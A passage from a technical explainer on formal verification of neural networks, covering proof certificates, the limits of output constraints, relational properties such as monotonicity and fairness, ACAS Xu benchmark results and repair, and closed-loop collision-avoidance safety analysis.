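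Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference output is itself a rounded result. A counterexample very close to the boundary may pass on one machine and fail on another. A tool could even prove a property correctly for real numbers and lose 150 points because the network violates it when its arithmetic is rounded. The penalty would be fair to anyone who plans to run the network, even though the tool had no bug.

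### Proof certificates

A "sat" verdict comes with evidence that anyone can test, but an "unsat" verdict usually doesn't. A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

For the query "y ≥ 1.5" about the small network, a certificate could consist of two cases. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the network computes y = x1 − x2, and the certificate lists three inequalities:

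x1 ≤ 1,
0 ≤ x2,
1.5 ≤ x1 − x2.

Adding them and cancelling x1 and x2 leaves 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The other case is the same with x1 and x2 swapped. In a larger network, each case also lists a multiplier for each inequality, applied before adding, and the verifier's work is to find the right cases and multipliers.

The checking program confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality comes from the query or from the network's equations in that case, and that the inequalities sum to a contradiction. It needs only addition and multiplication, so it can use exact fractions. If this checker, which is much smaller than the verifier, is correct, then a certificate that passes is a valid proof even if the verifier has bugs, rounds carelessly or was written by an AI coding agent. However, certificates can be very long. One of this simple kind would need a separate contradiction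 for nearly every one of the 1.5 million splits that Reluplex made on property 1.

Katz and colleagues named such externally checkable proofs as future work in 2017. The competition still did not require them in 2026, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring "unsat" proofs as a longer-term goal.

A certificate applies only to the formula that the checker receives. If a user mixes up units and leaves the input region empty, the query is unsatisfiable and its certificate will pass. If the equations describe the network in real numbers, so does the certificate, and the unit with the constant 16,777,216 would still get a valid certificate. The checker also doesn't verify the translation from the network file into equations. Roy and colleagues write that the lack of a definition of queries in the first version of VNN-LIB held back work on certificates. Version 2.0 removes that obstacle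 for queries but not for the ONNX network files.

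## What does an output constraint leave open?

If the query is right, the proof accounts for rounding, and an independent checker has accepted the certificate, then the network's output lies in Y for every input in the region X. But the proof doesn't show which members of Y the network produces, because any output in Y satisfies the constraint.

A network whose weights are all zero and whose last constant is 0.7 outputs 0.7 for every input. It satisfies "y ≤ 1.5", as does the small network, which computes |x1 − x2|. It also satisfies "y ≤ 0.8", which the small network violates. Someone who chose between the two by counting proved properties would therefore pick the constant network, which is useless because it ignores its input.

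A collision-avoidance network can also satisfy an output constraint and still give dangerous advice. Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy it by advising a left turn whenever the intruder is slightly to the left and a right turn whenever it is slightly to the right, which would steer the aircraft towards the intruder.

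Networks that ignore their inputs can satisfy 184 of the 186 queries in the ACAS Xu benchmark, while the trained networks satisfy 139. Each of the 45 networks could always output a score of 0 for one chosen turn, 1 for "clear of conflict" and 2 for the other three advisories. The score for "clear of conflict" is then below the limit in property 1 and is neither the highest nor the lowest, so properties 1 to 4 hold for all 45 networks. These make up 180 of the queries. Choosing a suitable turn for each network also satisfies properties 5, 7, 8 and 9. Only properties 6 and 10 fail, because they require "clear of conflict".

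Properties 3 and 6 apply to the same network, but Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" in its region and Property 6 requires it in a different one. A constant network therefore cannot satisfy both.

### The mixing test

The following test separates output constraints from stronger requirements. Let f and g be any two functions that satisfy a property, and let h be a function that takes its output from f at some inputs and from g at the others. If every such h also satisfies the property, then the property constrains the output at each input separately.

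Output constraints pass this test. At any input x in X, h(x) equals either f(x) or g(x), and both lie in Y. The argument still works if the permitted set varies with the input, so that Y becomes Y(x). "y ≤ x1 + x2" therefore passes, and so does the requirement that a network give the same advisory as a lookup table. (The mixture h may jump where the pattern changes, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce a jump exactly. This doesn't matter, because the test is about which functions the property accepts.)

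Conversely, if there are only finitely many inputs, every property that passes the test is an output constraint. Let Y(x) be the set of outputs that satisfying functions give at x, and take any function h whose outputs all lie in these sets. At each input, some satisfying function agrees with h. We can start with one satisfying function and, one input at a time, replace its output with that of a satisfying function that agrees with h there. Each resulting mixture satisfies the property, and the last one is h.

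With infinitely many inputs, a property can pass the test even though no list of permitted outputs at each input expresses it. One such property is "the function is bounded", which passes because a mixture of two bounded functions is bounded. Mathematicians call a set of functions that passes the test decomposable. *Decomposability, Convexity and Continuous Linear Operators in L¹(μ,E)* (2019) states that a set of integrable functions that contains all its limits is decomposable exactly when a set of permitted values at each point describes it. *Set-valued stochastic integrals for convoluted Lévy processes* (2023) credits this theorem to Hiai and Umegaki, who published it in 1977.

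An output constraint checks each input separately, so it cannot express monotonicity, the requirement that the output never fall as an input rises. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that decides on loans: if it approves one applicant, it should also approve another with a higher income and otherwise the same details. Suppose one lender approves every income above 20,000 and another every income above 60,000. Both are monotone. A mixture that follows the first lender up to 40,000 and the second beyond that is not, because it approves an applicant who earns 30,000 and rejects one who earns 50,000. The fault appears only when someone compares the two decisions. Each decision matches one of the original lenders', so the mixture satisfies any output constraint that both lenders satisfy.

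Whether local robustness passes the test depends on how it is defined. It passes if the user fixes the correct label beforehand. Lemesle and colleagues instead require every nearby input to get the label that the network gives to x_0. A classifier that always outputs "cat" and one that always outputs "dog" both satisfy this version, but a classifier that matches the first on some inputs and the second on others may not. For a single trained network, the difference has no practical effect, because the user can run the network on x_0 and write that label into the query.

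The constraint "do not advise clear of conflict" also does not guarantee that the aircraft avoid a collision. Suppose the ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and an intruder 13,000 feet straight ahead flies towards it at 600 feet per second without turning. If the ownship also flew straight, they would meet after ten seconds. If it turns steadily left or steadily right at 3 degrees per second, they pass about 1,800 feet apart. A third controller switches between strong left and strong right every 1,300 feet of distance. The distance shrinks by about that much each second, so each turn cancels the one before, and after ten seconds the ownship has moved less than 200 feet to the side. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, count a horizontal separation below 500 feet as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft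 have also lost vertical separation. All three controllers satisfy the constraint throughout.

Any output constraint that accepts both the left-turning and the right-turning controller also accepts this mixture. An output constraint that guarantees safety must therefore reject at least one of the two safe controllers, for example by requiring a left turn in every head-on encounter. Such a constraint may still be useful because it is simpler to check than a whole flight. Julian and Kochenderfer cite earlier work that derived properties of this kind from the aircraft's equations of motion.

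Seshia and colleagues make much the same distinction, based on the evidence needed to show a violation. A single input and its output can show that a network violates a trace property, while showing that it violates a hyperproperty takes two or more such pairs. They count monotonicity and robustness around all inputs as hyperproperties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the word differently, for guarantees that cover any input and not only inputs close to the data. By that usage, "y ≤ 1.5 for every input" would be a hyperproperty, although each output can be checked on its own.

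### Which specification demands more?

One property is at least as demanding as another if every function that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Enlarging X or shrinking Y never makes a property less demanding. But many pairs of properties cannot be ranked this way. Properties 1 and 2 of the ACAS Xu set, which share the same region, are one such pair. A network that assigns "clear of conflict" a score of 1400 and everything else 1000 satisfies only property 1, while one that assigns them 1600 and 2000 satisfies only property 2.

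Properties with a larger input region X also tend to have a looser output constraint Y, and a count of proved properties doesn't show these differences. Property 5 allows only one of the five advisories, but its region fills about six billionths of the network's input space. Property 7 covers essentially the whole input space of its network but rules out only the two strong turns.

The strictest choice of Y(x) permits only the correct output at each input, Y(x) = {r(x)}, where r is a reference function. For the small network, r(x) is |x1 − x2|. For most tasks, nobody has such a function, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if we could specify correctness, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier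 than programming the solution.

The ACAS Xu lookup tables supply a reference, but the networks only approximate them, so they would fail a requirement of exact agreement. Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS, an open-source system that advises climbs and descents, and compressed its 1.22 GB table into nine networks totaling 103 KB. The networks gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that training does not guarantee a correct network, so an attempt to prove full compliance can fail because the network does not comply. A useful specification has to allow some deviation from the reference, and someone has to decide which deviations are harmless.

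When there is no reference function, researchers use a substitute for it. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from the existing algorithms for a task, on the grounds that the quality and relevance of the competition's expert-written specifications "remain unclear". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network as the standard for the first, so any mistake in the second network becomes part of the specification.

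The most common substitute for a full specification is to require the network to give the right label throughout a small region around each training input. Geng and colleagues found that, for a standard set of handwritten digits, these regions contained none of the test images. Misclassified inputs lie closer to the training images than the test images do, so any region small enough to exclude them is too small to contain a test image.

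Geng and colleagues therefore define the input region X by the network's own behaviour. For each digit, they record which ReLUs are on and which are off for nearly all training images of that digit. X is the set of all inputs that produce this pattern. These regions covered up to 84% of the test images, and a verifier could prove that the network assigns the corresponding digit's label throughout them. But because the pattern comes from the network, a region can include inputs that the network misclassifies. One verified region for the digit 1 contains a test image labelled 7, which Geng and colleagues present as a flaw in the data.

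### Are the ACAS Xu properties only sanity checks?

Julian and Kochenderfer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the ACAS Xu properties. Two years later, they described the properties as "only sanity checks that ought to hold", which do not guarantee that the aircraft stay safe over time. The constant networks above support this view, since they pass nearly all of the checks but would be disastrous in flight.

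One reply is that the checks find faults. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier results in which 35 of the 45 networks violate at least one property. We learn little when a network passes a sanity check, but a failure can reveal a defect that average accuracy hides. Albarghouthi similarly writes that the properties do not cover all possible scenarios but are important to check.

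*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends partial specifications that state necessary conditions for correctness, because a complete specification is unattainable. A counterexample to a necessary condition proves that the network is wrong, but a proof that the condition holds rules out only one way of being wrong. It is difficult to know whether a condition is necessary. Katz and colleagues accepted the many violations of property 2, so they evidently did not treat that property as necessary. Albarghouthi reports that a number of researchers, himself included, consider specification harder than verification.

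The properties can also serve as evidence for certification, although they fall well short of what aviation standards require. Clavière and colleagues explain that engineers normally break down the requirements for a whole system into a correct and comprehensive specification for each component, then show that each piece of software behaves exactly as specified. A network usually has only example data in place of that specification. Clavière and colleagues accept that local properties help describe the expected behaviour, but they move the proof of safety to the whole system.

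Output constraints are also part of that larger proof. Julian and Kochenderfer use verifiers such as Reluplex to find which advisories a network can give in each small part of the input space, and then work out where the aircraft could go under those advisories. Each verifier query checks an output constraint. The safety argument determines which constraints to check, so the results can be combined, whereas experts chose the ten properties one by one.

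### What repair and training change

When a property fails, a developer can change the network's weights until it holds. This is called repair. The property alone cannot guide the repair, because many different networks satisfy it. Here are three ways to make the small network satisfy "y ≤ 0.8":

| New output | Inputs whose output changes | Average change over the square |
|---|---|---|
| \|x1 − x2\|, capped at 0.8 | 4% | 0.003 |
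| 0.8 × \|x1 − x2\| | Nearly all | 0.07 |
| Always 0.7 | Nearly all | 0.38 |

A verifier returns the same result for all three. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) therefore make it a secondary goal of repair that the network still performs well on its original task.

Boetius and colleagues study a common method for repairing a network that violates a property. A verifier finds a counterexample, an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network satisfies the property at every counterexample found so far, and the two steps repeat until no counterexample remains. They could not prove that this loop always ends for neural networks with a bounded input region.

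*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the weights by resuming ordinary training with an added penalty. The penalty for a counterexample is a multiple of max(0, −c), where c measures how well the network satisfies the constraint there and is negative for a violation. The penalty disappears once the network satisfies the constraint at that counterexample. Training on the original data preserves the rest of the network's behaviour.

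The original training data for the ACAS Xu networks are not public, so Liang, Wu and colleagues sample inputs and treat the original network's outputs as correct wherever they satisfy the property. A report of "no loss of performance" can then mean only that the repaired network still behaves like the original, including in the many states where the original disagrees with the lookup table.

The reported side effects are small:

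- *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repaired a network for property 8 on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional region. The new network provably satisfies the property everywhere on those slices, and it gave the right answer on all 5,466 inputs chosen to detect damage. It also corrected 94.69% of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices. The other 290 or so remained, so property 8 as a whole was still false.
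- Liang, Wu and colleagues changed the weights of ten neurons in each of three networks. In tests on 10,000 violating and 10,000 compliant inputs per network, the repair corrected every violation and caused no new ones. An earlier method, CARE, corrected 99.6% on average and damaged 0.15%.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Liang, Wu and colleagues define damage as the share of compliant inputs that violate the property after the repair, so a constant network that satisfies the property would also score 100% for correction and zero for damage. Their guarantee is also statistical because it rests on samples, and proving the property would still require a verifier.

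New weights can also change the advice in encounters that the property does not cover. Liang, Wu and colleagues warn that even a slight adjustment can introduce new faults, and a proof of the repaired property does not rule out faults outside its region. A developer would have to check the other properties again and compare the new network with the lookup table.

Another approach is to build the property into training from the start. Liang, Wu and colleagues quote accuracies of about 89% to 98% for ACAS Xu networks trained this way with the ART method, and report 100% on their own test set for networks they repaired by retraining. These figures come from different experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy this approach loses. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the training objective can differ from the property a verifier later checks, even for simple robustness, so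 a network trained for a property still needs a proof that the property holds.

Repair also assumes that the property is right. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use property 2 as a running example, and a successful repair removes behaviour that Katz and colleagues had decided to accept. The repaired network provably satisfies one more property, but nobody has shown that it is better at avoiding other aircraft.

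## How are requirements that compare several inputs or several networks checked?

A relational property compares the outputs that one network gives for two or more inputs, or the outputs of two or more networks. For two inputs x and x′ of a network f, it has the form

for all x and x′ in X: if R(x, x′), then S(f(x), f(x′)).

The condition R selects the pairs to compare, and S is the relation their outputs must satisfy. In some properties, S also depends on the inputs. A counterexample is a pair of inputs.

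| Property | Which inputs are compared | What the outputs must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in input i | x′ has a higher value of input i, all other inputs are equal | f(x′) ≥ f(x) |
| Global robustness | Each input differs by at most δ | Each output differs by at most ε |
| Individual fairness | Only a sensitive attribute differs | The decision is the same |
| Equivalence of f and g | Both networks get the same x | Each output of g is within ε of the matching output of f |

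In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues give fairness, interpretability and better generalisation as reasons for wanting monotonicity. Some tasks also require it. For example, a network that estimates how many rows a database search will return should not lower its estimate when the search range is widened.

Local robustness compares inputs, but it is an output constraint over a small region when the correct label is fixed in advance. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that its fixed input x_0 serves as a reference point. Global robustness has no reference point, because both inputs being compared can lie anywhere in X.

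Monotonicity can also be checked locally, around one fixed input. A competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace includes such checks for networks that predict the remaining life of a mechanical component. Some of its queries start from a fixed set of sensor readings and shift them by 5% to 20%. The network's prediction for the fixed readings is a known number, so each of these queries needs only one copy of the network. The benchmark also covers robustness and expected ranges, and in 2026 seven tools settled all 62 of its queries.

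Equivalence to a fixed reference g is a border case too. It passes the mixing test, although checking it involves two networks.

### Joining two copies

The standard way to check a relational property is to turn it into an output constraint on a larger network. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use this reduction under the name self-composition, which comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. They duplicate the network's graph, so that the combined network computes

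F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)).

F has twice as many inputs and outputs as f. The condition R becomes part of the input region, and the negation of S becomes the output part of the query. Any verifier that accepts these constraints can then search for a counterexample in the usual way. (This doesn't conflict with the mixing test. If we mix the outputs of two such functions F, the result usually no longer consists of two copies of one network.)

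Take the small network, y = |x1 − x2|, and suppose someone requires that y never fall as x1 rises. With x2 = 0.5, the input x1 = 0 gives y = 0.5, while x1 = 0.5 gives y = 0, so the requirement fails. In VNN-LIB 2.0 the query is:

```
1   (vnnlib-version 2.0)
2   (declare-network f
3     (declare-input X real [2])
4     (declare-output Y real [1]))
5   (declare-network g
6     (equal-to f)
7     (declare-input U real [2])
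8     (declare-output V real [1]))
9   (assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
10  (assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
11  (assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
12  (assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
13  (assert (== X[1] U[1]))
14  (assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Lines 2 to 8 declare the two copies. Lines 9 to 11 keep the inputs in the unit square (line 13 does this for U[1]). Lines 12 and 13 select the pairs to compare, and line 14 negates the requirement on the outputs. The answer is "sat", for example with X = (0, 0.5) and U = (0.5, 0.5).

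The requirement does hold in a narrower form. If we add `(assert (>= X[0] X[1]))`, both inputs have x1 at least as large as x2. The network then computes x1 − x2 for each, which rises with x1, so the answer becomes "unsat".

The `equal-to` on line 6 lets the verifier reuse bounds from one copy in the other. Roy and colleagues require both declarations to refer to the same network file, so separate files do not qualify even if their networks compute the same function.

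The `isomorphic-to` declaration is for networks that share a structure but have different weights. Roy and colleagues intend it for comparisons such as a network before and after retraining, or before and after quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits. The inputs and outputs of the two networks must have matching shapes, but their number types may differ. A query cannot mix types in one comparison, so a user who wants to compare a 32-bit network with one that outputs 8-bit integers has to declare both as `real` or convert the integers inside the second network. Declaring both as `real` leaves rounding out of the proof, even though rounding can be part of the difference between the networks.

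### Building the conditions into networks

Some verifiers accept only a box as the input region and a single threshold on the output. Boetius and Leue show how to express relational properties in that form by adding two small auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. The first maps each point in a box to a pair of inputs to compare. The second maps that pair and its outputs to a score that is zero or positive exactly when the requirement holds.

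For monotonicity of the small network in x1, the box can contain three numbers a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The first auxiliary network returns

x = (min(a, b), c) and x′ = (max(a, b), c).

ReLUs can compute the minimum as well as the maximum, since min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). The points of the box produce exactly the pairs that monotonicity compares. The second auxiliary network computes s = f(x′) − f(x), and the property is s ≥ 0. At a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, s is −0.5, which gives the counterexample found above.

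This construction differs in one respect from Boetius and Leue's. Their definition orders the two values of input i but lets all the other inputs differ freely between x and x′, which makes it much stronger than monotonicity. Two inputs with the same x1 and different x2 would count as a pair in either order, so their outputs would have to be equal, and the network's output could depend only on x1. The sum x1 + x2 would fail, although it increases with x1. Using the same c in both inputs avoids this problem and uses one fewer variable.

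For global robustness, each point in the box consists of an input x and a shift of at most δ for each coordinate of x. The first auxiliary network returns x and the shifted input, with any coordinate that has left the input region moved back to its nearest bound. The score is ε minus the largest difference between corresponding outputs for the two inputs. Boetius and Leue use the same approach for limits on how fast the output may change and for a form of fairness.

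Boetius and Leue contribute a translation that lets people try a general-purpose verifier on properties that have no specialized tool. It also allows a comparison with specialized tools where they exist, though Boetius and Leue do not expect it to make those tools unnecessary. They cite earlier successes with global robustness and individual fairness as evidence that verifying global properties is feasible.

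### Why the bounds become loose

Joining two copies of an ACAS Xu network doubles the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600 and squares the number of on-off combinations. If all five inputs can differ between the copies, the input region has ten dimensions, so halving the range of every input once produces 1,024 boxes instead of 32.

The loss of precision is often worse than the growth in size. Suppose two inputs to the small network differ by at most 0.05 in each coordinate. Then z = x1 − x2 differs by at most 0.1 between the two copies, and so does y = |z|, so a requirement that the outputs differ by at most 0.15 holds. The linear bounds described earlier are exact for a single copy, giving 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and they give the same range for the second output, y′. Subtracting the two gives only y − y′ ≤ 1, which is too weak to prove the requirement because the bounds for each copy don't use the fact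 that the two inputs are close.

A relational abstraction keeps track of the difference between matching units in the two copies. Let d = z − z′, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so h1 − h1′ lies between 0 and d. For the second unit the difference in the inputs is −d. This gives the linear bounds

h1 − h1′ ≤ (d + 0.1)/2 and h2 − h2′ ≤ (−d + 0.1)/2.

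When we add them, d cancels and leaves y − y′ ≤ 0.1. Swapping the two inputs gives the same limit on y′ − y. This proves the property without splitting on any ReLU, and the bound is exact.

The same approach works for two networks with similar weights. Suppose a compressed version of the small network computes 0.9·h1 + h2 instead of h1 + h2. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 1. But when both networks receive the same input, the difference is 0.1·h1, or at most 0.1. This example is unusually easy because the two networks have identical hidden units. In a deep network whose weights have all changed, the differences can grow from layer to layer, and the verifier may still have to split.

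PyRAT's developers say its relational zonotopes let it handle the new kinds of query in VNN-LIB 2.0. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to pairs of inputs. Its ACAS Xu experiments use the original benchmark's input region and compare inputs up to 0.1 apart. If that distance is in the competition's scaled units, it equals about 6,000 feet in ρ or 36 degrees in an angle, which is enough to justify different advice.

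The paper's image experiments cover much less of the input space. For handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, the pairs come from a neighbourhood of one seed image, in which each pixel may change by between 2/256 and 12/256 of its range. The two images in a pair may differ by up to 3/256 per pixel. For CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, the time limit rises from half an hour to two hours as this difference grows, because each subproblem takes much longer to solve. Such a proof has no fixed reference image, but it covers only pairs within the neighbourhood.

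### Limiting the comparison to confident outputs

The obvious definition of global robustness for a classifier requires any two inputs within a distance δ of each other to get the same class. Boetius and Leue point out that this forces the network to give every input the same class. Any two inputs in a box can be connected by a chain of steps no longer than δ, and the class can't change at any step.

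Individual fairness can have the same problem. The general definition that Athavale and colleagues quote requires the same decision for applicants who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and whose other attributes differ by up to ε. Suppose income is one of those other attributes. Two women with slightly different incomes can then both be compared with the same man, so all three must get the same decision. Repeating this step extends the requirement to any two incomes. With ε = 0, the definition requires only that changing the sensitive attribute alone never changes the decision.

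One solution, used in the table above, is to limit how far the scores may move instead of requiring the same class. Another, which Boetius and Leue also formalise, gives the classifier an extra class that means "not robust here" and exempts the inputs that receive it. Athavale and colleagues exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. Their property is

if x and x′ are close and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

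The confidence, conf, comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores s_1, s_2, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(s)_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …).

The largest of these numbers is the confidence. Two neighbouring inputs may get different classes if the confidence is at most κ for both.

Suppose the small network decides whether two values are "far apart", meaning y > 0.5. Let the score for "far apart" be 10(y − 0.5) and the score for "close together" be 0. The confidence is then

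1 / (1 + exp(−10·|y − 0.5|)).

If the coordinates of two inputs again differ by at most 0.05, their outputs y differ by at most 0.1. If the two inputs also get different classes, their outputs lie on either side of 0.5, so each is within 0.1 of it. The confidence is therefore at most 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The property holds for κ = 0.74 and fails for κ = 0.7. At κ = 0.74, the guarantee applies to the roughly 79% of the input square where the confidence exceeds 0.74.

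Athavale and colleagues check such properties by joining two copies of the network. They replace the softmax, which the verifiers available to them did not support, with a linear over-approximation, and prove bounds on the resulting error. They built the method into Marabou, a solver based on a modified simplex algorithm, and tested it on four networks trained on public datasets. A binary search over κ finds the lowest confidence for which the tool can prove the property. The true threshold may be lower because of the over-approximation.

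The value of κ means little by itself. If we divide both scores in the example by ten, every input keeps its class, but the confidence never exceeds 0.63. The property with κ = 0.74 then holds trivially because no input has a confidence above 0.74. Any network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the definition, however erratic its decisions are. A useful result would therefore include the share of realistic inputs with a confidence above κ.

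### The ACAS Xu networks in 2026

The 2026 competition had two relational benchmarks based on the ACAS Xu networks, each with 50 instances and about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report the following results:

| Tool | Monotonicity: violations found | Network comparison: proved | Network comparison: violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 40 | 0 |
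| Vibecheck | 50 | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| NNV | 50 | – | – |

All 50 monotonicity properties are false. It is unknown how much this matters, because Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained a description of either benchmark, and no other publication seems to give a definition. It is unclear which inputs have to rise, which scores have to rise with them, and whether the queries allow any tolerance. A strict monotonicity query counts any drop in a score as a violation, whether it is one millionth or enough to change the advisory. It is also not obvious that a good collision-avoidance network should be monotone, since a small change in distance can make a different turn preferable.

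Some trained networks do satisfy monotonicity requirements. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the competition's NN4Sys benchmark, including monotonicity properties of networks that estimate database results or choose the quality of a video stream.

The network-comparison benchmark is called "isomorphic", which suggests that it compares networks with the same structure and different weights. Ladner and colleagues list 50 networks for it, but the original set has only 45, so either some of the files are new or the count refers to pairs. α,β-CROWN settled every instance, and its 46 proofs are consistent with the scores. PyRAT received no penalty, so its 40 proofs are probably all among the same 46. The results show that current verifiers can often settle comparisons between networks of this size in under two minutes. We can't tell from them how similar the networks are without knowing the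 tolerance and what kind of changes were made.

### A reference as a stand-in for correctness

Monotonicity, robustness and fairness each rule out one kind of fault. Equivalence to a trusted reference constrains the output for every input, so it is the closest available substitute for full correctness. The reference can be a lookup table or a larger network that someone has already examined.

Equivalence also lets properties of the reference network carry over to the other network. Suppose every score of a compressed ACAS Xu network f is provably within 50 of the corresponding score of the larger network g. If g's score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1450 throughout the region of property 1, then f's score is at most 1500 there, so f satisfies the property. If g scores "strong right" more than 100 below every other advisory, f also gives "strong right", because one score can rise by at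 most 50 and another can fall by at most 50. If the margin is smaller, the two networks may give different advisories even though they are equivalent within the tolerance.

A comparison with the lookup tables is closer to the original design, but it is harder in practice because the tables jump from one entry to the next, while a network's scores change continuously. If the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong left" between two neighbouring entries, the network will almost certainly switch slightly before or after the halfway point, so even an excellent network would fail a requirement of exact agreement there. The requirement that PyRAT's developers describe avoids this problem if each box of encounters spans neighbouring entries, because it allows the network to give any advisory that the table gives somewhere in the box.

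The five tables contain nearly 450 million entries in total. With one box per entry and one second per query, the check would take about 14 years on one machine, or a little over five days on a thousand machines. Many queries should be quick, because few ReLUs can switch within such a small box.

The existing networks would fail this check, since they often disagree with the tables where a turn is needed. A weaker specification could use the costs in the table and accept any advisory whose cost is within some amount c of the lowest:

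Y(x) = { a : cost(x, a) ≤ lowest cost at x + c }.

A weak left turn in place of a strong one would pass wherever the two have almost the same expected cost, while "clear of conflict" would fail wherever its expected cost is much higher than that of turning. Choosing c still requires a judgement about safety, and a difference in expected cost does not measure the distance between aircraft.

The table can be checked too. Boniol and colleagues store the tables as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent yes-or-no functions of binary digits. To check that a set of encounters always gets "clear of conflict", they intersect that set with the table's entries and with the set of entries that have any other advisory. The property holds if the intersection is empty. They added an eleventh property whose input region includes a condition linking the speeds of the two aircraft, and it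 held in all five cases. They call this property relational, but in the terms used here it is an output constraint over a region that is not a box, because it links two quantities within one encounter and does not compare two encounters.

A result of this kind can carry over to a network. Suppose the table gives only "clear of conflict" throughout some region, and in each small box the network gives only advisories that the table also gives in that box. Then the network gives only "clear of conflict" in every box inside the region. The table's mistakes carry over too, so if the table gives bad advice throughout a box, a network that passes the comparison also gives bad advice there.

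## What must be proved to show that two aircraft will not collide?

A car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Suppose someone has proved that the network driving the car brakes whenever the gap is at most 10 m. A network that waits until the gap is exactly 10 m satisfies this constraint, but the car then hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10), or about 17 m/s. The proof is correct, but the threshold is far too short for this speed, and the query does not describe the brakes.

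It is enough to brake whenever the gap is at most v²/10 plus the distance the car covers before the network runs again. If the network runs ten times a second, this threshold is 42 m at 20 m/s. To find such a rule, or to show that a network keeps the car safe without one, we have to reason about the network and the car together.

### The closed loop

Engineers call the physical system that a controller acts on the plant. In collision avoidance, the plant consists of both aircraft. The network's output changes how the ownship flies, which changes the network's next input, so network and plant form a closed loop. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the control period is one second, and each cycle has four steps:

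1. The controller samples the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft.
2. It converts them into the network's inputs and picks the network that belongs to the advisory now in force.
3. The network computes five scores, and the controller selects the advisory with the lowest.
4. The ownship follows that advisory during the next second, while the controller works out the one after it.

The advisory in force is the controller's memory. Two encounters with the same geometry can get different advice because they got different advice a second earlier, so the system's state must include the current advisory as well as the state of the aircraft. If a pilot carries out the advisories, the plant also includes the pilot's delay and strength of response.

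The safety claim is now about whole encounters. No encounter that starts in a given set of states may ever bring the two aircraft too close. "Too close" usually means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Clavière and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide such claims for every plant with nonlinear equations of motion, whatever the controller, so they compute an over-approximation of the states the system can reach.

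### One second of an encounter

Let x be the intruder's position to the right of the ownship and y its position ahead, both in feet. Clavière and colleagues give this set of states as an example:

x in [−20, 0], y in [8000, 8500], relative heading in [3.10, 3.14] radians,

with speeds of 700 feet per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder, and "clear of conflict" in force. The intruder is ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship. One cycle of their method works like this.

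The method first computes where the aircraft could be after one second. They close at about 1,300 feet per second, and the intruder drifts sideways by up to 25 feet, so x then lies in [−45, 0] and y in [6700, 7201], with the bounds rounded outwards. The aircraft could also collide during that second, so the method computes a larger box that covers every moment of it and checks that this box does not overlap the 500-foot circle around the ownship.

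It then converts the original box into distances and angles and uses a verifier, ReluVal, to bound the five scores. It keeps every advisory that might have the lowest score. If both strong turns are possible, the method makes two copies of the new box, one for each turn, and repeats the cycle for both.

### How the error grows

Each cycle starts from the previous cycle's over-approximation, so errors build up over time as well as from layer to layer within the network.

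Turning alone can cause this. Suppose we know the intruder's position to within a square 100 feet wide, and the ownship turns at 3 degrees per second. Seen from the ownship, the square rotates by 3 degrees each second. A method that draws a new upright box around the result every second multiplies the box's width by cos 3° + sin 3°, or about 1.05, each time. After 40 seconds the box is about 730 feet wide. The true set is still a square of the original size, and an upright box around it never needs to be wider than 141 feet.

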